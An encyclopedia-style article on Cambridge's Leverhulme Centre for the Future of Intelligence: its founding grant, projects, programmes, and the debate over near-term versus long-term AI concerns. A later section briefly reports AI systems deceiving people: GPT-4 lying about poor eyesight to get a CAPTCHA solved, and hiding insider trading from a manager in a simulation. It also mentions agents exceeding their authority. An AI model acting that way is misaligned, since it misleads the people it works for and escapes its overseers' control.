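# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge

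## What the centre is and how it was set up

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge whose members study the nature, ethics and effects of artificial intelligence. It opened in October 2016 with a ten-year grant of £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research. Its members come from fields including machine learning, literary studies, philosophy and design. The subjects in CFI's *About the project* include algorithmic transparency, automated warfare, consciousness, feminist AI and geopolitics. The centre has two partner groups, which it calls spokes, at Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. A group at Oxford was part of the original design but has since dropped out.

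Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, became executive director in 2026. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, is academic director. He also co-directs the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which has housed the centre since 2023, according to the institute's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Most of the centre's work is academic research, but some members also write recommendations for the British government, the EU and the UN, and others build tests of what AI systems can do.

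CFI grew out of an older Cambridge centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose researchers work on threats to humanity's future such as climate change, disease, war and new technology. CFI's founders wanted to keep CSER's worry about very powerful AI and also study many other subjects.

### Four terms for AI risk

Writers on AI tend to sort their concerns by how capable the machines are. *Near-term concerns* are about harms from systems already in use, such as bias or the loss of privacy. CFI's *AI: Narratives and justice* includes the notorious case of a Google tagging function that labelled some Black people as gorillas. Google responded by removing the label "gorilla". *Long-term concerns* are about the harms people expect from much more capable machines. One such concern is how the people who build a system can make sure it still does what they want if it can out-plan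 them.

Two more terms describe the size of a risk. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not it threatens human survival. A war in which autonomous weapons killed tens of millions of people would be a catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. Stephen Hawking gave an example in his speech at the centre's opening, transcribed in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He warned that AI could develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours, and that its creation could be both the biggest event in the history of our civilisation and the last.

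Existential risks are only one kind of catastrophic risk. "Long-term" doesn't mean "existential" either, though people often use the words interchangeably. Whether a machine could ever count as a person is a long-term question that CFI took up from the beginning, and it matters even if nobody goes extinct. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, already worried lawyers and diplomats in 2015, and they could do catastrophic harm.

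### The Trust's competition and the Cambridge bid

The Leverhulme Trust used to make mostly small grants. In 2013, according to its accounts (Leverhulme Trust, 2023), it spent just over £50 million on about 500 of them, or roughly £100,000 each. It then invited British universities to compete for research centres that could cost a hundred times as much. The University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* quotes the Trust's call for "bold, disruptive thinking, capable of creating a step-change in our understanding".

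Someone who was answering applicants' questions during the competition wrote in Fundermental's blog post *Picking Winners* (2015) that the Trust wanted the research equivalent of the Holy Grail. A proposed centre had to be "realistic" and so new that nothing equivalent existed anywhere in the world.

Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding executive director of CSER, developed their proposal at CSER. The demand for novelty was probably awkward for them, because CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, already had people working on the risks of high-level AI. A centre for AI catastrophe alone would have looked too similar to both. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed something wider, and when the centre opened, the University of Cambridge (2016) called it the first of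 its kind to examine "both risks and benefits, short and long term". The rules of the competition may therefore explain part of CFI's breadth, but that is an inference from the call. The founders gave a different reason, that worries about advanced AI belonged in a broader context.

The bid was one of four that succeeded, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, and the Trust went on to fund ten such centres by the end of 2023. The other winners of the 2015 round included a centre for forensic science, which suggests that the competition was open to a wide range of subjects.

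### What the founders promised in December 2015

Cambridge announced the award on 3 December 2015, and most of the coverage repeated the university's press release. In the release, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the centre would build on CSER's work on high-level AI and also look at different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons and drones.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) was more explicit in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, written for readers of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He wrote that CFI would have "the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core". Its remit would be broader than that of CSER, which focused on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence (intelligence well beyond the human level). He gave lethal autonomous weapons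 as an example of a near-term challenge for the centre. His longer-term examples were the philosophical and practical problems people would face if someone built a greater-than-human intelligence later in the century.

He also tied the centre to the "Puerto Rico Agenda", the research priorities that came out of a conference the Future of Life Institute held in January 2015. The conference helped turn AI safety from a preoccupation of a few institutes into a subject that mainstream computer scientists would publicly endorse. Elon Musk had since given $10 million for research grants in the area. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that CFI would provide long-term support, which those grants could not. With ten years of funding, good researchers could expect to make lasting careers in the field, and he hoped to raise longer-lasting funds as well.

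It is unclear how literally to take the word "core", because Ó hÉigeartaigh was writing for people who already cared about AI safety. The post also passed on news of jobs at FHI and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In its newsletter of January 2016, the Leverhulme Trust, which funded CFI, described the centre's task as developing a new interdisciplinary research field on the long-term impacts of AI, which includes safety among many other topics. Both descriptions put the long term first, but only Ó hÉigeartaigh's made safety the organising purpose, and neither specified what share of the work it should get.

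### The core grant

The centre's *core grant*, from the Leverhulme Trust, was worth £10 million over ten years. It paid for the centre itself, while other funders later paid for particular projects.

Some reference pages wrongly list this sum as an endowment. A university invests an endowment and spends the returns, so £10 million at a 4% return would yield £400,000 a year for as long as the capital lasted. The core grant gave CFI more than twice that each year, but only for a fixed period.

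The Trust's rules for these centres were strict, at least in the next round. The University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* sets them out for Oxford staff who were thinking of applying:

- At least 75% of the money had to go on research staff, a category that took in research assistants, postgraduate students and the cost of replacing people's teaching.
- The remaining 25% at most could cover technical help, travel and consumables.
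- The Trust paid nothing towards buildings or overheads, so the host university had to provide the offices.
- There was a review part-way through the grant.
- The Trust would not normally give a follow-on grant. If a centre outlived its award, that was up to the grant holder or the university.

These are the terms for 2018, and the Trust may have worded those for the 2015 round differently. If the same split applied to CFI, at least £7.5 million went on people. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten new postdoctoral posts at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial, Berkeley and elsewhere, most of them probably starting in April 2017. Dividing £750,000 a year among ten posts gives £75,000 each, before paying for any doctoral students or teaching cover.

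That sum is decent for a humanities centre but small for one spread over four universities. Price counted ten projects in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a short account for the European Philosophy of Science Association. Most of them employed one or more postdocs under an academic leader. There were about ten posts, so a typical project had one full-time researcher and a professor who had another job. Anything larger needed outside money. The Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind jointly funded the study of AI stories around the world, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded a project on evaluating AI systems.

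### Four universities and a humanities centre

The Trust allowed a centre to have a hub at one university and spokes at others, including universities abroad. CFI's hub was Cambridge, and each of the four sites had a well-known lead.

| University | Lead in 2015 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge (hub) | Huw Price, academic director | Philosophy |
| Cambridge (hub) | Zoubin Ghahramani, deputy director | Machine learning |
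| Oxford | Nick Bostrom | Philosophy; director of FHI |
| Imperial College London | Murray Shanahan | AI and robotics |
| Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Computer science |

The leaders of two of the three spokes were known for worrying about the long term. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, had called the arrival of machines more intelligent than people "the biggest event in human history". Bostrom's institute, FHI, had worked on the subject since 2005. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) described FHI as the largest research institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. The school was FHI's parent body and so not impartial, but FHI had few rivals at the time. Bostrom said the money would let him expand FHI's research. The long-term part of the programme therefore relied from the start on people who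 did not work in Cambridge.

Cave, the executive director, managed the centre day to day. He took the job in 2016, before the October launch, and his first task was to set the centre up. The University of Cambridge introduced him to its staff as a philosopher, diplomat and writer who had worked at the British embassy in Berlin and overseen international negotiations for the Foreign Office. Price was particularly pleased by his international experience because he thought the future of AI had to be discussed globally.

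Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) played a larger part in setting up the centre than the coverage of killer robots suggested. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that he and his colleagues developed the proposal at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), but CSER's own *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) credits both CSER and CRASSH. Price said that a proposal across four universities and so many disciplines could not have happened without CRASSH's "vision and expertise". CRASSH exists to bring scholars from different faculties into joint projects, so it could help a philosopher who needed engineers, lawyers and political theorists in one bid.

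The new centre then joined the School of Arts and Humanities. It was separate from CSER, although the two have run a programme together. The School was an unusual home for a centre on AI, and CFI was also unusual within the Trust's competition. Many first-round proposals had been framed around the physical and life sciences, so the Trust hoped the next round would bring bids that drew more on the social sciences and humanities. CFI, led by a philosopher and based in the humanities, already did so.

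### From separate projects to five programmes

Hawking opened the centre on 19 October 2016. Margaret Boden, a pioneer of AI research who sat on CFI's advisory board, spoke the same evening. Hawking feared that machines would become too capable, whereas Boden said that AI's limitations bring grave dangers when people use it uncritically.

CFI began with seven projects for a three-year first phase. The university named four of them at the launch, and Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* listed six from the centre's new website. Together, the two lists include all seven. The descriptions below draw mainly on CFI's *Completed Projects*.

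- **Science, value and the future of intelligence.** Philosophers of science looked for the value judgements hidden in scientific ideas of intelligence.
- **Policy and responsible innovation.** How can technologists, policymakers and others work together, and can the industry develop a culture of safety?
- **The value alignment problem.** Researchers sought methods to stop AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values.
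- **Kinds of intelligence.** What sorts of intelligence are there, in machines and in living things?
- **Autonomous weapons: prospects for regulation.** The premise was that the military value of such weapons is a strong incentive to develop high-level AI.
- **Agents and persons.** Researchers asked what kind of agent an AI system is, partly by comparison with non-human agents we already know, such as companies and nations.
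- **Trust and transparency.** This project, which the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller led, was about how AI systems reach their decisions and when people can rely on them.

The list may not be complete. In October 2016 the university also mentioned work on AI and democracy, and the political theorist David Runciman was a project leader at CFI from that year. By the time Price wrote his account there were ten projects, including ones on democracy and on the stories people tell about AI.

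Ten small projects are hard to manage and explain, and CFI later grouped its research into programmes, of which there are now five. Only two of the original seven projects survive by name: Kinds of Intelligence is a programme, and Trust and Transparency is a project within one. The other five are in the archive, including value alignment, the most technical long-term safety project among them. Some of the archived projects' questions carried on under new headings.

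Researchers in the Kinds of Intelligence programme compare machines with humans and other animals. CFI's *Kinds of intelligence* describes the ultimate aim as a map of possible biological, artificial and hybrid intelligences, which should improve predictions about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The programme has projects on consciousness and creativity, among others, and an "Atlas of Intelligences" that includes bacteria, bee colonies and hagfish.

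**AI: Narratives and Justice** covers the culture around AI and its effects on justice. One group began with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and studied how stories about intelligent machines affect research and regulation in the English-speaking West. Others work on gender, race and colonial history, and how people imagine drones.

Weller directs the **AI: Trust and Society** programme, which covers AI that is already in use. Its members study fairness, accountability and the effects of AI on democracy. A typical problem, from CFI's *AI: Trust and society*, is a medical system that performs impressively although nobody can fully explain its individual decisions. The programme also has a project on how religious communities view AI.

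The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says its "AI: Innovation and Praxis" programme connects theory to practice. The programme's members develop tools and methods for building beneficial AI and study AI as an aid to creative work.

**AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR)** is CFI's programme on long-term risk, which it runs jointly with CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs the programme, which covers foresight, governance, safety and security, and the global politics of AI. Among other things, its members look for risk scenarios that other researchers have neglected, such as those that start with malicious use.

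The stated aim of CFI's programme *AI: Futures and responsibility* (AI:FAR) is to work out how AI can be developed over the long term so that it is "demonstrably safe" and does humanity as much good as possible. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh described the core of the entire centre in nearly the same words. By that measure, the core is now one of five programmes. However, the number of programmes is a poor guide to money or staff, and the programmes overlap. The philosopher Henry Shevlin and the AI researcher John Burden are both listed under AI:FAR and Kinds of Intelligence, and the project on global politics, which Kerry McInerney and Haydn Belfield co-chair, belongs to both AI:FAR and Narratives and Justice.

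## The argument that near-term and long-term AI concerns belong together

CFI's founders put research on long-term risk and on today's AI into one centre. In January 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for connecting the two in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The journal, then new, had invited them to write it, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

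Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described two groups of researchers, one working on near-term concerns and the other on long-term ones. Many people think the two sets of problems have nothing to do with each other, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered a mistake. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are now choosing research directions, making policies and forming collaborations on a range of AI issues.
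2. Those choices could make a significant difference to what happens in the long run.
3. Researchers who care mostly about the long run therefore have a good reason to take near-term work seriously.
4. Long-term researchers, for their part, do big-picture forecasting and plan for contingencies, and near-term researchers could use the results.

Suppose a government sets up an inspectorate to check hiring software for bias. If much more powerful systems arrive ten years later, the government will already have inspectors, legal powers and practice in examining companies' products. A government that let companies check themselves would have to start from nothing. Looking ahead can also help with current problems. A lawyer drafting rules for security cameras would do well to ask what software will be able to infer from the footage in ten years.

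The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is an empirical claim about what could happen. Only some near-term decisions will last. A rule about one kind of database may be irrelevant in twenty years, while a habit of letting outsiders inspect AI models may matter a great deal. The argument gives long-termists a reason to care about only the decisions that last.

The argument also places a stronger demand on long-termists than on near-term researchers. Long-termists "should" look at near-term work because it may shape the outcome they care about, while near-term researchers only "could benefit" from the forecasts. Two researchers could accept all four steps and still disagree about whether a grant should go to an audit of hiring software or to research on controlling a superintelligence.

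### Four dimensions instead of two camps

A year later, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl of FHI in Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of CFI objected to the division itself, which people who propose to bridge the two camps take for granted. They agreed that researchers have different priorities, but thought that "near-term" and "long-term" described the differences badly.

One problem is that writers use "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several things at once. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a careers guide whose author defined near-term issues by time, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that come with much more advanced AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly mixed time with certainty when they wrote that near-term challenges have fairly clear players and parameters and that longer-term ones are less certain.

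Prunkl and Whittlestone split the distinction between near-term and long-term AI concerns into four dimensions and treated each as a scale. AI-generated disinformation, which isn't their example, can fall almost anywhere on these scales.

| Dimension | Question | Disinformation at the near end | Disinformation at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced is the AI? | Someone uses an existing model to write fake news stories | A system plans and runs an influence campaign with no human direction |
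| Impacts | When do the effects come? | A faked recording misleads voters in the week before an election | Over decades, people stop trusting recordings of any kind |
| Certainty | How well do people understand the problem? | Fakes exist, and anyone can collect examples | Nobody knows whether a whole society can lose its ability to settle facts |
| Extremity | How large is the harm? | A fake image ruins one person's reputation | A government acts on a faked message during a nuclear crisis |

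Anyone who has to label AI concerns as either near-term or long-term will probably call disinformation near-term, because the technology already exists. That label hides the distant, uncertain and very large harm that existing technology could do. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that researchers had neglected the long-term effects of current systems for this reason. They asked, for example, whether the injustice that today's algorithms perpetuate could become irreversible, and they described their own work as addressing such questions.

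A related essay, the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, argues for looking 5 to 15 years ahead. It also discusses disinformation, describing how language models could run fake online personas and corrupt the information that people rely on. The essay bases its choice of period on the Collingridge dilemma. People can't predict a technology's effects before it is well developed, and once the effects are clear it is often too late to change them. Looking 5 to 15 years ahead may make it possible to study the effects while there is still time to act.

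Capabilities and impacts both concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone saw certainty and extremity more as motives for choosing one subject over another. These motives are in tension, since working on the most extreme harms usually means accepting a lot of speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this tension might be a central cause of the divide.

Researchers can argue past each other when they mistake a disagreement about priorities for one about timing. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. His main target was Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how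 important and feasible it is to work on the problem now.

The four dimensions are more useful for describing research than for settling disputes. Someone who thinks the worst-off people alive today should come first holds a moral view that none of the four scales captures. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledged this and listed moral disagreement separately. Their account of the tension between certainty and extremity also slightly weakens their case. If people drawn to extreme harms mostly end up working on distant, speculative questions about advanced AI, then "long-term" loosely describes a real group.

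### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

*Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed that the near-term and long-term communities make *incompletely theorized agreements*, a term from constitutional law for agreements in which the parties settle what to do but leave open why. In a famous example, governments with very different religions and philosophies accepted the same list of rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Matthijs Maas wrote most of the paper on a doctoral grant from the University of Copenhagen and had joined CSER by the final edits, so his contribution was not CFI work.

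This kind of agreement suits a dispute that nobody is likely to resolve soon over a practical problem that can't wait, such as disinformation. A legislature might consider a law that makes automated accounts identify themselves, like the one California has passed. One supporter wants to protect voters from fraud at the next election. Another fears that a society flooded with fakes will be unable to respond to a pandemic or a war. Both can back the same clause, so legislators hear one request instead of two competing ones. Stix and Maas also suggested norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, and rules against opaque systems that steer people's behaviour.

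They supported the case for unity with three historical examples. In the early 2000s, a public feud among nanotechnologists reduced their field to a caricature. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA, and scientists united against missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. These examples can't prove much, since the stakes and politics differed and the nanotechnologists might have had little influence even if they had been united.

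Stix and Maas acknowledged drawbacks. An agreement without shared reasons can break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. In the example of automated accounts, supporters would disagree over an exemption for small websites, which might hardly matter for elections but leave a gap in wartime. The parties may also agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", without settling on a policy or openly arguing about their differences.

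An incompletely theorized agreement works when both sides want the same law. It is less useful when they compete for the same funding, because it gives a foundation little help in choosing between two research proposals.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had earlier tried to change who was on which side. Baum (2016) made the case briefly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, two weeks before CFI opened, and then at length in Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He called the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and thought the line between them was in the wrong place. Some people in both camps build AI for its intellectual interest, and some care mainly about its effects on society. He wanted the second group, whom he called "societalists", to recognise each other as allies, and he gave them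 three things to do together:

- They could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. Such norms tend to last, so they would still be there when today's long-term AI had become near-term.
- They could do technical research that helps with any system, such as research on avoiding side effects. A military drone that kills civilians and a future stock-trading superintelligence that attacks people would both be doing harm on the way to some other goal.
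- They could press for policies and institutions that outlast particular technologies, and for AI experts to work in government.

Baum expected this alliance to talk mostly about near-term AI, since politicians and most AI researchers find it easier to care about. Stix and Maas instead proposed that the two camps stay separate but cooperate on one policy at a time, which is more modest and probably easier to carry out.

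Baum's new dividing line has also become less useful. The loudest opponents of both camps are now the people whom Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls AI accelerationists, who fear that excessive caution and regulation will stop AI from helping humanity flourish. Almost all of them would say they want AI for the good of society, which makes them societalists by Baum's definition.

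### The quarrel over attention

The most common objection to focusing on long-term AI risks is that it takes attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that worry about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Roytburg and Miller (2025) set out the argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely disasters leaves less for harms that fall mostly on marginalised people, who must then wait for justice until somebody has dealt with a speculative threat.

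By the 2020s people more often called the two camps *AI ethics* (bias, privacy, accountability) and *AI safety* (control of very capable systems, and existential risk). They fell out publicly in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in giant AI experiments and drew more than 33,000 signatures. In May a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

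The critics responded quickly. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". An editorial in *Nature* argued that people should stop talking about a future doomsday when AI poses risks today. Some critics suspected a deliberate attempt to divert attention from present harms. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, collected these replies. He had expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but nearly all such demands came from ethicists.

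The safety side did not necessarily give present harms equal weight. People who think one problem is far more serious than the rest can ignore the others. Hinton said that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias, though he added that bias is happening now and needs confronting urgently. Häggström says that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two of the harshest critics of the safety movement, left out the second half of that remark when they quoted it.

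The view that attention to present harms crowds out the gravest risks deserves the same hearing. Baum explains it through the principle that all lives matter equally, including those of people not yet born. There could be far more future people than present ones, so even a small chance of preventing extinction seems to outweigh almost anything else. Baum finds it ironic that the principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias can also lead them to neglect it. The argument can also be made without counting future generations, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of 80 million deaths.

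Anyone can turn a small probability into a large expected loss this way, so a lot depends on where the 1% comes from. If Whittaker is right, the figure is close to zero and every pound spent on the risk is wasted. Häggström therefore thinks the dispute depends on whether the risk is real. The case for it is that people can build machines much better than humans at the skills needed to take over, perhaps soon, and that such machines may pursue goals that are bad for us unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. He argues that uncertainty about both claims doesn't justify assuming they are false, but he admits that the case isn't proven.

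Another gap in the expected-loss argument is that it treats work on present harms as useless against extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that current AI can make other existential risks worse through its effects on politics and society. For instance, a country in which nobody trusts official information will handle an engineered plague badly. This is a more specific version of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's step 2. The paper doesn't show that reducing present harms is the best way to prevent a catastrophe, and it gives no estimate of how large the effect is.

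Some critics now take a middle position. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation that works mostly on present problems, takes long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), but objects when superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need governing.

### Testing the distraction claim

The AI safety and AI ethics camps have been arguing about whether concern for one reduces concern for the other, which researchers can partly measure. Häggström writes that if the amount of concern about AI is fixed, any gain for safety is a loss for ethics, but if talk of extinction makes more people care about AI in general, ethics may gain as well.

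*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich university initiative on digitalisation. Different participants saw different accounts of AI's risks. Those who saw accounts of catastrophe became more worried about it, but they didn't become less worried about present harms. Häggström describes two smaller efforts from 2023 that point the same way. In one, an experiment, people who had heard about AI safety gave more support to work on ethical problems. In the other, measures of attention to AI ethics rose after the open letters, although the popularity of ChatGPT could easily explain that.

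These results are fairly good evidence against the idea that worrying about one problem makes a person worry less about another. But Crawford's complaint was also about money and conferences, and a survey can't show how a foundation or a parliament divides its time. For that reason, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the distraction claim as contested.

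The claim that talk of extinction fed the hype has a different weakness. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT may have attracted investors first, and that the rush of investment then made people worry about extinction. Companies have also shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which would be odd if they were trying to hide those harms.

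Other researchers, Roytburg and Miller, mapped who had written with whom in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between them. Much of the contact therefore depends on a few busy authors.

Roytburg and Miller's headline figure of 83.1% seems to describe how rarely people who work only on safety collaborate with people who work only on ethics. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed inside the group. Those two numbers produce exactly 83.1% overall if the calculation leaves out "mixed" authors, who had worked on both. When Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, 51% of authors with two or more papers fell into that category.

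Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, by how far their authors engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement". Of the rest, 72 mentioned the other field's concerns without engaging with its positions, 59 did serious bridging work and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack.

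A language model did the first round of sorting, and the two researchers checked a sample. Their agreement with it was modest at first but rose after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons convinced them, so the final figures aren't fully independent of the model. The 95.4% also includes a great deal of ordinary specialisation, since someone writing a proof about fairness metrics has no particular reason to mention extinction.

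Bridging seems to work best on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. Safety researchers have methods for training a system to follow preferences, and ethicists ask whose preferences those should be. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness against attacks, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers covered. Under Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's definitions, a university centre can also fall short of bridging if it divides the work and never discusses how the parts fit together. CFI runs that risk because it has separate programmes, though several of its researchers belong to more than one.

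### When long-term problems arrive early

In 2019, a researcher who worried about AI agents exceeding their authority, or about AI systems doing AI research, would have counted as a long-termist. In 2025 and 2026, AI laboratories reported both happening in their own work. Earlier signs included a test, described in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the model persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out) by claiming to have poor eyesight. Other researchers put GPT-4 in a simulated trading firm, where it acted on inside information and hid this from its manager. In 2024, Häggström called such cases isolated and relatively harmless.

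He already wanted people to stop saying "long-term". The most respected forecast of 2020 had put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many leading experts thought it might come before 2030. He found it confusing to use "long-term" for something that could happen within a few years.

AI agents can now exceed their authority, are known to do so, and can cause immediate harm, so the problem has moved to the near end of three of the four dimensions. Only extremity is still in dispute, because a company may be able to repair the damage after an agent enters the wrong computer system, but a permanent loss of human control could not be undone.

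Automated AI research has advanced less. Laboratories already use models for part of the work, but safety researchers most fear a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress becomes many times faster. This may not happen, but the consequences would be extreme.

The distinction between near-term and long-term concerns is largely obsolete as a statement about dates, and Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice to say exactly what one means looks better than it did in 2020. The dispute continues because dates were never its main subject. A critic can accept every laboratory report and still think the step from a misbehaving agent to human extinction is speculation, while a safety researcher can read the same reports as early warnings of something much worse. They still disagree about how much evidence an extreme claim needs before people act on it.

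The test gives mixed support to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. Step 4 is fairly well supported. Long-term researchers described these problems years before they appeared, and although they were wrong about the timing, a near-term researcher who had listened would have been better prepared. The evidence for step 2 is weaker. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both fields now have methods for tracing and reducing harm from misuse. Ethicists, for example, publish standard descriptions of a model and its limits, and safety researchers write structured arguments that a system is safe. But the two fields could have developed similar tools separately. Confirming step 2 would require showing that a rule or method designed for, say, biased software has since made a dangerous agent easier to control.

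The new incidents do concern both camps. When an agent breaks into a system without permission, safety researchers want to know why the controls failed, and ethicists want to know who is responsible and who pays for the damage. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point in December 2022, when users had just learned how to get around ChatGPT's restrictions. He argued that people who want AI to be less racist and people who fear being killed by AI have the same problem, because the companies don't know how to control their products.

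Torres thinks the safety movement and the accelerationists have common roots, and that safety researchers will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they can control it. Häggström rejects this conclusion, but he concedes that the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and kept racing. Now that those laboratories report the behaviour they had warned about, an ethicist has some reason to ask whether joining forces with them would restrain them or only improve their reputation.

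It is too early to say whether the reports have brought the two communities closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers were still almost the only people studying self-improving AI agents, but their sample includes no papers after July 2025.

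## The joint programme with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CFI does most of its work on long-term risk through AI:FAR, its joint programme with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded CSER at Cambridge in 2012, and Price later became CFI's first academic director. Rees is an astrophysicist and a former president of the Royal Society. Tallinn co-founded Skype and was an early investor in Anthropic.

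AI is only one of CSER's subjects. In 2017 its staff brought policymakers and academics together to discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. One of their main worries was that biology was advancing too fast for the treaty's institutions to keep up. CSER researchers have also published on geoengineering, biodiversity loss and the environmental harms of high-yield farming.

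### How the two centres divide the work

CSER studies global risks of any origin and CFI studies AI from any angle, so the two centres overlap on global risks from AI. Research on the history of robots in film would belong at CFI, and research on the threat of engineered viruses would belong at CSER. Research on how a government should inspect a dangerous AI system could belong at either, and several people working on this have belonged to both.

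Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the main link between the two centres. According to the Leverhulme Centre, he managed an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology from 2011 to 2014. He became founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) while that programme was still running. According to CSER, he secured its funding and recruited its research team.

The centres started with different funders, as the Leverhulme core grant was for CFI and CSER had to find its money elsewhere. They have been closer administratively since 2023, when both became part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, but have kept separate names and remits.

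### AI: Futures and Responsibility

AI:FAR has three aims: to understand which developments in AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects, to find ways of improving those effects, and to get governments and companies to adopt the results. Its work on malicious use pursued all three. Members helped write a report that described how criminals and hostile states might use AI and proposed defences. In 2019 Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin took recommendations based on it to the European Commission's expert group on AI.

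Members look for measures that would do good in many possible futures, because nobody knows how AI will develop. A law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, for instance, would be useful whether progress is fast or slow. A plan that works only if superintelligence arrives in 2040 would be a much riskier use of their time.

Henry Shevlin and John Burden co-direct the programme with Ó hÉigeartaigh. CFI lists fourteen people under AI:FAR, but that number is a poor measure of the programme's size. One of them, Jess Whittlestone, left in 2021, and several others do much of their work in CFI's programme on narratives and justice. The list also omits Avin, the CSER researcher who co-led two of AI:FAR's most ambitious reports.

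Funding is less well documented. One of the few public figures comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which lists a recommended $280,000 for AI:FAR out of about $19 million for the round. In the fund's grant rounds, a panel of judges advises a wealthy donor, in this case Tallinn. The judges estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation, and an algorithm turns the estimates into grants. At the £75,000 a year per post that CFI's core grant would have allowed, $280,000 would pay for about three researchers for one year.

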